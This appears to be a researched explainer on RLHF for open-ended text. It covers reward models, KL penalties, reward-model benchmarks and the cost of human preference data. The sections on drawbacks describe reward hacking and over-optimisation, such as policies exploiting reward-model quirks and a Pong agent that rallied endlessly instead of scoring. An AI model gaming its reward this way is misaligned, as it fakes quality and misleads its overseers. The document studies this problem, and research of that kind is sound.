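# RLHF for open-ended generation: the cost of reward models and the problem of reward hacking

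## What RLHF is and why open-ended tasks need it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any answer a single numerical score. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, and other developers have used it for assistants such as Gemini and Claude.

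Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the system did. For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the answer to a sum with the correct answer, or by running a piece of code against a set of tests. Where such a check exists, developers have little reason to bring in human judges. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers chose checkable rewards over RLHF because every training prompt had an unambiguous programmatic check, so they did not need a reward model, whose noise might have swamped the training signal.

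Open-ended generation means producing text for which many answers are acceptable and no automatic check of correctness exists. Examples include summaries, stories, advice and most conversation. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, give the example of a reply to a harmful request, which should explain the risk, refuse, cite the relevant rule and offer a safer alternative. A program has no single correct answer to compare that reply with. Such prompts are common. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, sorted the prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's models and found that open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of them, while classification and question answering made up about 18%.

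Researchers long measured the quality of summaries with a formula called ROUGE, which counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports how often ROUGE picked the same summary of a pair as human labelers. ROUGE agreed with them about 57% of the time on summaries from an ordinary model, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the study's best models, where the differences in quality were finer.

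People can make those distinctions without being able to write them down. They also find it easier to compare answers than to score them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found early on that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparing two answers is also often much easier than writing an ideal one. RLHF relies on this difference in difficulty.

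### One post through the pipeline

A Reddit post from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset illustrates the steps. A nervous 20-year-old man asks for tips on his first ever date, which is tomorrow. He and a girl he met at a festival a few days ago will cycle half an hour to the beach. The task is to summarise the post in fewer than 48 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

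**Supervised fine-tuning.** Training starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token across a large body of text. The researchers trained it further on Reddit posts paired with summaries the posters wrote, from a filtered set of 123,169 posts. The resulting model writes a fluent summary of the beach post, in which the poster is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring. It leaves out that this is his first date, which is why he is asking. Training by imitation does little to prevent this kind of mistake, because it treats important errors and harmless synonyms alike.

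**Comparisons.** Labelers then see a post with two summaries and choose the better one. The candidates come from several sources, including the current model and the original human-written summaries. For the beach post, the human-written summary does mention a first date, but says it came "after 3 years in a relationship", which a reader could take to mean that he has just broken up with someone. By reading both summaries, a labeler can judge whether that is worse than leaving the first date out. The project collected 64,832 such comparisons.

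The reward model is a copy of the supervised model with an added layer that outputs one number. The researchers trained it so that the difference between two summaries' scores predicts the odds that a labeler will prefer one to the other. They then shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

**Training the policy.** Finally, the supervised model writes new summaries and the reward model scores each one. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the supervised model to make summaries like the high-scoring ones more likely. No person reads the summaries at this stage. After training, the model's summary of the beach post mentions the first ever date, the cycling, the request for tips and the nerves.

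It also ends with "Thanks!", which adds no information. The feedback-trained models had learned to write longer summaries, and length explained part of their success. But even after a correction for length, labelers preferred the larger feedback-trained model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. Without that correction, they preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

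### Policy, reference policy and KL divergence

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The *reference policy* is the model before reinforcement learning, which in the Reddit example is the supervised model. Developers keep a frozen copy of it to measure how far training has moved the policy.

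The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one plain and one flattering, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives the flattering answer 0.9 and the plain one 0.1. For each answer, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, weight the result by the new probability, and add up:

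KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

The KL divergence is zero when the trained policy matches the reference policy. If the reference policy gave the flattering answer only one time in a thousand and the trained policy gives it every time, the divergence is ln(1000), or about 6.9 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The measure is therefore most sensitive to a policy that starts producing text the original model would hardly ever have written.

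That is also the text on which the reward model is least reliable, since it learned from comparisons of more ordinary responses. RLHF therefore usually maximises the reward minus a penalty:

objective = average reward − β × KL divergence

β sets how much drift lowers the reward. If β is 0.1, the move in the first example lowers the reward by 0.037 points and the move in the second lowers it by 0.69. Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the policy from producing text too unlike what the reward model saw in training, and discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer.

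### From simulated robots to chatbots

The modern form of RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but cannot specify or demonstrate. They asked people to compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. With 900 comparisons, gathered in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips without a hand-written reward function. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to a pretrained language model, GPT-2. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of its text. For summarisation they used 60,000, and the resulting models were "smart copiers" that mostly copied whole sentences from the source. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used larger models and supervised their labelers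 more closely. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to general instructions, with about 40 contractors. Their labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026), the InstructGPT recipe was standard for a few years. Since then, attention and much of the computing have moved to training models for mathematics and code with checkable rewards. RLHF remains one stage among several, and much of its "human" feedback now comes from other AI models.

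In *Rufus-Air*, published in September 2026, Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon train a model in eight stages, with mathematics and code early and RLHF last. They put RLHF last because they consider its reward the easiest to exploit, and a late, short stage gives the model less opportunity to do so. RLHF then raised the model's win rate on a creative writing benchmark, judged by another language model, from 38.6% to 53.0%. The original developer's own model, built from the same base, scored 60.3%, so the result is stronger evidence for including an RLHF stage than for this version of it.

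### The two reported drawbacks

Jiang and colleagues repeat the common complaint that RLHF has high training costs and is susceptible to reward hacking. In support, they cite *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). That paper provides strong evidence on exploitation of the reward model but much less on cost. The expense it names is collecting human preference labels, which had made it difficult to measure the problem carefully.

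Behind the second complaint lies Goodhart's law, an adage that Gao and colleagues give as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reward model's score is a measure of this kind. It can track human preference well on the text people compared and still go wrong once an algorithm searches for whatever scores highest. Two terms describe what happens, and writers often use them interchangeably:

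- **Over-optimisation** is a pattern over the course of training. The policy keeps gaining reward after true quality has stopped rising or has begun to fall.
- **Reward hacking** is a kind of behaviour. The policy earns a high score without the quality that the score was meant to measure. *AutoRule* (2025) describes it as exploiting idiosyncrasies of the reward model without genuinely improving the response.

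Stiennon and colleagues saw over-optimisation in their project. They trained a range of policies against an early reward model to different degrees and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries, but harder training made them worse, and for the most heavily trained policies the reward model's predictions ran opposite to labelers' preferences.

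A clear case of reward hacking comes from before language models. In one test, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human judges with a program that chose whichever clip earned more reward in the game, and they collected all its comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a reward model that captured only part of the goal. The policy then learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same rally indefinitely.

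### What "high training cost" can mean

The complaint about cost is harder to assess, because it can refer to three separate bills.

Human labels require recruiting, training and paying people to make the comparisons. Jiang and colleagues stress this cost when they object to large-scale pairwise annotation. For their Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labelers' time, plus much of their own time to maintain quality.

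The reward model is trained by ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of comparisons, and it can be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save compute.

In the reinforcement learning loop, the policy generates new text throughout training, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm updates the policy. For the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser, this took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running 320 graphics processors for a day.

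Whether RLHF takes a lot of compute depends on the comparison. Ouyang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for their largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one such unit is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations per second). That is about twelve times the 4.9 used for supervised fine-tuning, but less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. They concluded that the amount was modest. Someone who already has a pretrained model and is choosing between fine-tuning methods could reasonably consider it large.

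Chang and colleagues used an existing open reward model and commissioned no new human labels, so in their RLHF stage they had to pay only for the reinforcement learning loop. Saving on labels carries a risk, however, as shown by the Pong player, whose reward model was trained without comparisons from later in training. Ziegler and colleagues found a similar problem in text. For Reddit summaries, labelers preferred, 71% of the time, a policy trained with fresh comparisons throughout to one whose comparisons all came from the original model. On the simpler style tasks, collecting the extra comparisons made no clear difference.

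## How human comparisons become a reward model

A language model converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and its output layer turns that list into a probability for every possible next token. In LLaMA 7B, the hidden state holds 4,096 numbers, according to Liu and colleagues. A reward model replaces the output layer with a *head*, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Most implementations use the hidden state at the last token, according to Lambert's *Reward Modeling*. By that point the model has processed the prompt and the whole response.

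The head's weights start out random, so the first scores are meaningless. Training on comparisons makes them meaningful and adjusts the rest of the model along with the head.

### From two scores to a probability

A comparison contains no score for the reward model to imitate, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength. The probability that item A beats item B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If an item's strength is e raised to the power of its score, the probability depends only on the gap between the scores:

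P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

Suppose the reward model scores two summaries of the Reddit post about the first date, giving 1.3 to the one that mentions the first date and 0.3 to the one that leaves it out. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the first summary is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73.

The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice:

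- If the labeler chose the first summary, the loss is −ln(0.73) ≈ 0.31.
- If the labeler chose the second, the loss is −ln(0.27) ≈ 1.31.

If the two scores had been equal, the loss would have been 0.69 whichever response the labeler chose. Training on a comparison raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's. The gradient on each score is equal in size to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 for the expected label and 0.73 for the surprising one. The surprising label therefore has almost three times as large a gradient, whether the labeler noticed something real or clicked the wrong button.

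Liu and colleagues point out that if only the head is trainable, this procedure is a logistic regression on the difference between the two hidden states. The procedure assumes that each response has a single underlying quality, which labelers' choices reflect with some noise. Under that assumption, a 73–27 split among labelers means that the preferred response is somewhat better. But the split could equally mean that 27% of labelers want something else, and the loss is the same in both cases.

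The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.3 and 100.3 would give the same probability and loss as any other pair one point apart. Because labelers compare responses to the same prompt, the model could also add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing the loss. A single score is therefore weak evidence of whether a response is good. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that the scores from their best model of this kind ran from −33.5 to 2.65 on a standard test set, and they advise comparing scores only between responses to the same prompt. Developers have to set the zero point by convention, as Stiennon and colleagues did with the human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled the scores to a variance of one.

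### Getting more comparisons from each prompt

Reading a prompt takes time, and a labeler who has read it once can judge more than two responses. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four responses and asked for the best. The formula extends to this case, with the probability that a labeler picks a given response equal to e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four scores.

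Ouyang and colleagues asked instead for a full ranking of four to nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four responses yield 6 and nine yield 36. The comparisons within a ranking are far from independent, since they all come from one person's ordering of the same responses. When the researchers shuffled them into the dataset as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. It began to memorise the training responses because each appeared in up to eight separate updates.

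The solution was to average the losses from all of a prompt's comparisons into one update. The model stopped overfitting, and its accuracy on unseen comparisons improved greatly. This also saved computing, because the model processed each of the nine responses only once to get the scores for all 36 comparisons.

### How accurate reward models get

People who judge the same responses often disagree, which limits what any reward model can learn from them.

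| Study | Judgment | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four (chance is 25%) | Researchers with each other | About 60% |
| | | Researchers with hired labelers | 38% on sentiment, 46% on Reddit summaries |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| | | Labelers with researchers | 77% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Preference between responses | Labelers who supplied training data | 72.6% |
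| | | Labelers who supplied none | 77.3% |

The reward models come close to these figures. Ouyang and colleagues' models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labelers who supplied their training data and 69.6% of those made by other labelers, so the models had learned mostly shared preferences rather than individual ones.

A reward model can agree with labelers more often than they agree with each other. Suppose labelers split 84 to 16 on every pair of responses. Two labelers picked at random would agree 73% of the time, but a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a random labeler 84% of the time. A reward model with 72% accuracy may therefore still have considerable room to improve.

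Reward models become more accurate with more data and more parameters. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, so going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 raised it by a little over 3%. Doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model began to approach the accuracy of a single human. These trends may not hold for much smaller datasets. Gao, Schulman and Hilton later found that reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger models are also not always practical, since Ouyang and colleagues found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

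A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on which responses are in the test. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits to improve summaries, and their 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of the time that other people preferred it. The model did worse when an improvement made the summary shorter. When the researchers swapped people's roles in a summary, so that it described the wrong person doing something, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. But when both summaries came from feedback-trained policies, the reward models agreed with labelers only 62% of the time. These comparisons matter most during reinforcement learning, because the reward model then scores only the policy's own writing.

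### Ratings and written verdicts

A reward model can also learn from ratings, or give its judgment in words. Developers long had little evidence on which approach works best, because public datasets held either ratings or comparisons and rarely both. Wang and colleagues, at Nvidia, collected both for the same responses. Annotators rated each of two responses on a five-point scale, then said which was better, by how much, and why. The researchers then trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways and tested the results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A model's score is essentially the percentage of pairs it ranks correctly.

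A *regression* reward model learns to predict the rating itself by minimizing squared error. The best one scored 93.0. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5, or 92.7 when the researchers multiplied each comparison's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". They concluded that the data's format mattered little as long as training used all the information in the data.

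A Bradley–Terry model that started from the regression model did better than either approach alone, reaching 93.7, and 94.1 after a further adjustment to its weights. Comparisons evidently capture something that ratings miss, since annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. The advantage of ratings is that a predicted 4 means "perfectly helpful" whatever the prompt, so regression models are useful for filtering training data by a fixed threshold.

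A *generative* reward model writes out its verdict as text. Wang and colleagues trained one version on annotators' written reasons, which scored 88.1, and another only to name the better response, which scored 90.0. They used fewer than 7,000 training examples, though, and warn that a different dataset could give different results. Writing a justification can also take hundreds of tokens, whereas the other types of reward model need about as much computing as a single token.

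*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter generative model that was rewarded in training for agreement on individual criteria as well as for the right verdict. Without the reward for the criteria, the verdicts kept improving but agreement on the criteria collapsed, so the written reasons no longer matched the decisions they were meant to explain. The model trained with both rewards was then used to choose preferences for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses instead of on scores. The resulting policy had a higher average win rate on two chat benchmarks than policies trained with single-number reward models or with written checklists.

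### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Developers use a reward model to train a policy, but training one just to test the reward model is expensive. Instead, they usually measure the reward model's accuracy on a benchmark and hope that higher accuracy will mean a better policy. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the benchmark RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF.

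One possible remedy is a harder benchmark, such as *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,865 prompts, mostly from real conversations that earlier benchmarks had not used. On most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing earns 25%. One category covers prompts with several equally good answers. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, for example, the reward model should score "red" and "green" well above any wrong answer without strongly favouring either. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best reached 84.1, and a generative judge came second with 82.1.

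The researchers then tested whether these scores predicted results in best-of-n sampling, which draws several responses (here 16) and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Across 113 reward models, average benchmark scores correlated strongly with average best-of-n results, at 0.87.

The results were different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with PPO against 17 reward models. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that were about equally good. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These reward models were trained from a different model than the policy was, although both derived from the same pretrained Llama. Policies also did worse when the prompts used to train the reward model differed from those used in PPO.

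Most tasks in the best-of-n test were mathematics, coding or factual questions with checkable answers, so the study is better evidence about reward models in general than about their use for stories or advice.

*R-Align* (2026) compared two generative reward models that had similar scores on three benchmarks, using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving in only one of them, and its performance collapsed in the other.

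### Why the size of the gap matters

Accuracy measures only whether the reward model's scores put responses in the right order. Best-of-n sampling uses only this order, so no reward model can do better for it than one that ranks perfectly. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between scores, because it shifts probability towards responses that score above average. If the policy's responses all score about the same, the algorithm gets almost no training signal.

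Suppose a policy writes three answers of different quality equally often, and almost never writes a fourth, which is gibberish. One reward model scores the three, from worst to best, at 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and the gibberish at −1. It ranks all four correctly, but nearly all of the range in its scores comes from a response the policy almost never writes. Another model scores the three, in the same order, at 0.1, 0 and 1, and the gibberish at −0.5. It gets one of the six pairs wrong, but it scores the best answer well above the others.

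In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the relevant quantity *reward variance*, which is the variance of the scores across responses the current policy is likely to write. In the example, it is about 0.00007 for the first reward model and 0.20 for the second. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes that minimum time ten times longer. They also prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong.

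The experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and treated scores from a strong existing reward model, the gold reward, as the measure of true quality. The researchers trained other reward models on different mixtures of comparisons from the public UltraFeedback dataset and on-policy comparisons, which are between responses from the starting policy. They also made an artificial reward model by compressing the gold scores without changing their order.

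| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version, which ranked responses perfectly, improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of accuracy and variance.

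These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to make the point, and Razin and colleagues say that accuracy is not always a negative sign. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on. With a learned reward model, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could eventually fall. Policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy. High variance alone does not help. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward did not rise accordingly. Which of the four worked best depended on the policy, which is consistent with the mismatches that Malik and colleagues found.

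Some reward model errors may even be useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Princeton group, analyses which errors slow the policy's progress. If the policy often writes a passable summary of the beach post and only rarely an excellent one, an accurate reward gives the passable summary an above-average score. Training then makes that summary more common still, and the policy can stay stuck there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the passable summary a low score steers the policy away from it.

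According to the same analysis, errors on responses that the policy almost never produces do little harm at first. But this guarantee weakens exponentially with the length of training, so it offers little assurance under heavy optimisation. For it to hold over a longer run, those responses must be rarer at the start.

Shang and colleagues used these ideas to build versions of ranking accuracy that count harmful mistakes more heavily. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the new measures usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

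For now, developers can't rely on benchmark scores to choose which reward model to download. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to one's own model and prompts, rather than simply reusing that reward model. This requires comparisons, and public collections of them are growing. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the successor to Nvidia's dataset, has more than 40,000 human-annotated samples, up from about 7,000 usable pairs. But experiments by Razin and colleagues suggest that some of the comparisons should be between responses from the developer's own policy, which no public dataset contains.

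## What human preference data costs

A developer that wants preference data on its own policy's responses has to pay people to compare them. Published estimates of the cost range from $0.67 to $20 per comparison.

The low figure comes from Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study that compared human labels with labels from a language model. They calculated it from Google Cloud's 2023 price list. The company's annotation service charged $90 to $129 for 1,000 units of classification work, with 50 words to a unit, or about $0.11 per unit. A Reddit post and two summaries of it averaged 304 words:

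304 / 50 × $0.11 ≈ $0.67

Lee and colleagues did not pay this price, because their human labels came from existing public datasets. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) mistakenly cites it as the amount they spent. The estimate leaves out the cost of training labelers and the higher pay of experts.

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on post-training at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, estimated in January 2025 that human preference data cost about $5 to $20 per comparison. He gave the figure without a breakdown in *The state of post-training in 2025*, a post on his newsletter, Interconnects.

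Differences in the work could account for much of the gap. Suppose a labeler reads a 100-word question and two 500-word answers. At Google's rate, those 1,100 words cost $2.42. If three people judge each pair to average out their disagreements, the price rises to $7.26. Expertise also raises the price. A specialist who earns $60 an hour and needs ten minutes per comparison costs $10, plus the recruiting company's share. Some projects ask labelers to hold a conversation with the model before choosing between two replies, which takes longer than reading a finished conversation.

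In an earlier Interconnects post, *A recipe for frontier model post-training*, Lambert recalls a rule of thumb that RLHF needs about 100,000 comparisons. The table shows the cost of buying 100,000 comparisons, and the cost of buying enough to have 100,000 usable ones after discarding a third.

| Price per comparison | 100,000 comparisons | 100,000 usable comparisons, with a third discarded |
|---|---|---|
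| $0.67 | $67,000 | $100,500 |
| $5 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| $20 | $2 million | $3 million |

A university group could perhaps afford the top row. The bottom row is a serious expense even for a well-funded start-up.

### Buying comparisons from a vendor

Developers can hire their own labelers, but many buy comparisons from companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which recruit and manage the labelers. Lambert's description of this process in his book on RLHF makes it sound much less orderly than buying computing time.

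Vendors have a limited supply of trained people, so they favour customers with large budgets or famous names. They often discount the first batches to attract a new buyer. Some have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. The standard contract may forbid buyers from publishing what they make with the data, which matters to anyone building an open model.

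After signing a contract, the buyer and vendor agree on written instructions for labelers that cover priorities and awkward cases. A labeler needs to know, for instance, whether a friendly answer with a small error is better than a curt answer without one. The buyer must also have its training code and tests ready so it can quickly tell the vendor whether the data is good.

Lambert gives the example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. At his prices, that would buy 25,000 to 100,000 comparisons. The early weeks are mostly for calibration. The buyer checks the first batches for labelers' misunderstandings and common cases the instructions missed, then revises the instructions. It expects to discard a larger share of these batches than of later ones.

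By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. If it isn't, the buyer has little room to change course because the vendor has already scheduled its workforce. Annotators may spend the last weeks comparing responses from a model that the buyer no longer trusts. Lambert thinks developers likely spend millions of dollars on comparisons that never contribute to a finished model, which would make each useful comparison cost more than its invoiced price.

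### Why comparisons go stale

A developer may not be able to pay for comparisons once and use them for years, because they record what people think of one model's responses, and training changes those responses.

Lee and colleagues point out that even within a single run, the reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses people judged. A developer can fix this by collecting comparisons of the latest policy's responses and training a new reward model, but this takes time, and any human labelers must be paid again.

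Preference data also transfers poorly between models. According to Lambert, each model has its own writing patterns, and comparisons work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one. His former team at Hugging Face tried to reuse one model's preference data for another, on a small paid contract, and failed. Human-written example answers are more reusable because supervised fine-tuning imitates them directly, regardless of what the current model tends to write.

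Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, shows how much fresh labelling a developer may want. Meta used 1.4 million preference pairs, which Lambert says it collected in 14 stages, an average of 100,000 per stage. It put the model through about five rounds of RLHF. Llama 3.1, released a year later, went through six rounds of preference training.

Lambert suspects that the repeated rounds were largely a matter of convenience, since vendors deliver data in instalments anyway and a series of small training runs lets a team catch mistakes early. The rounds therefore do not prove that old comparisons had stopped working, and Lambert acknowledges that the need for on-policy data is not well documented. Razin and colleagues provide more direct evidence, though on a much smaller scale. In their experiments, reward models trained on on-policy comparisons were better at judging the policy's own responses.

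### What Llama's post-training may have cost

At the published prices, Llama 2's 1.4 million preference pairs would have cost $938,000 at $0.67 each, $7 million at $5 or $28 million at $20. Meta has not confirmed any of these totals, and the lowest is hard to believe for long conversations judged by trained labelers.

In his 2024 post, Lambert thought it likely that Meta had spent $10–20 million or more on preference data alone, judging from Llama 2's numbers and from rumours. If Meta bought 1.4 million pairs, that would be roughly $7 to $14 per pair. By January 2025, he was giving the same $10–20 million as the cost of all of Llama 2's post-training, including example answers, safety work and other expenses. The two estimates agree only if preference data made up nearly the whole cost, so it is safer to treat them as rough order-of-magnitude guesses.

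For Llama 3.1, Lambert's estimate for all of post-training rises to more than $50 million. He believes that Meta used a similar amount of preference data, so more comparisons do not explain the increase. The team grew to about 200 people, and the models also grew. At $250,000 a person, the team would cost $50 million a year before any spending on labels. Lambert based his figures mainly on staff and data, and notes that computing would add to them.

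His own institute's Tülu 3 project, by contrast, bought no human data, yet he still puts its cost at over $1 million. Doing without human labels removes one large expense, but the rest of post-training is still expensive.

### The market in 2026

Since those estimates, much of the industry has moved from paying crowdworkers to paying professionals. Recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to an October 2026 Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At $170 an hour, a physicist who spends 15 minutes on a comparison earns $42.50, over twice Lambert's upper figure.

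Advertised rates for the same general kind of work vary widely between platforms, so a developer's bill depends heavily on which one it uses. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, compiled from public job boards, found that for a typical kind of work open to US residents in early December 2026, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. In law, medicine and finance, the median advertised rate was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

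Many of these people do not compare responses. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows Katya, a former journalist who found work through Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI companies. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. The job advertisement that led her to Mercor offered $45 an hour, and at that rate a three-hour task would cost $135. The client cancelled the project within days. On her next project, she rated real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions, which is closer to preference labelling.

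Mercor's finances show how large this wider market has become. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* cites company financial documents that put gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of that reporting, adds that around two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors and that June's sales were at an annual rate of $2 billion. Together, those figures would mean paying contractors about $3.7 million a day, close to Mercor's own claim, carried in August by The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), that it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day.

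None of these sources reports preference labels separately. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), by Mercor's chief executive, describes a business that sells custom tests, post-training and simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise. Preference comparisons may be a small part of that business.

Estimates of what individual developers spend have the same limitation and are less reliably sourced. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruiting firm's blog post, says a 2025 Time investigation found that each major lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on human-generated data. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs,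 who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

### Does human data cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, argue that human data now costs more than computing. They added up the 2024 revenues of the main labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, and compared the total with the computing costs of training six leading models from that year, among them GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. The labelling total was 3.1 times as large.

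The revenue figure looks plausible. Reuters reported that Surge AI took in over $1 billion in 2024 and Scale AI $870 million (Vinn and Hu, 2025, *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion*). But the revenue figure includes every customer and every kind of work, while the computing figure includes only the final training runs of six models. Zhu and Kang acknowledge leaving out earlier research and the cost of building data centres. If experiments, abandoned runs and other models brought the industry's total computing bill to more than 3.1 times the cost of those six runs, the conclusion would reverse.

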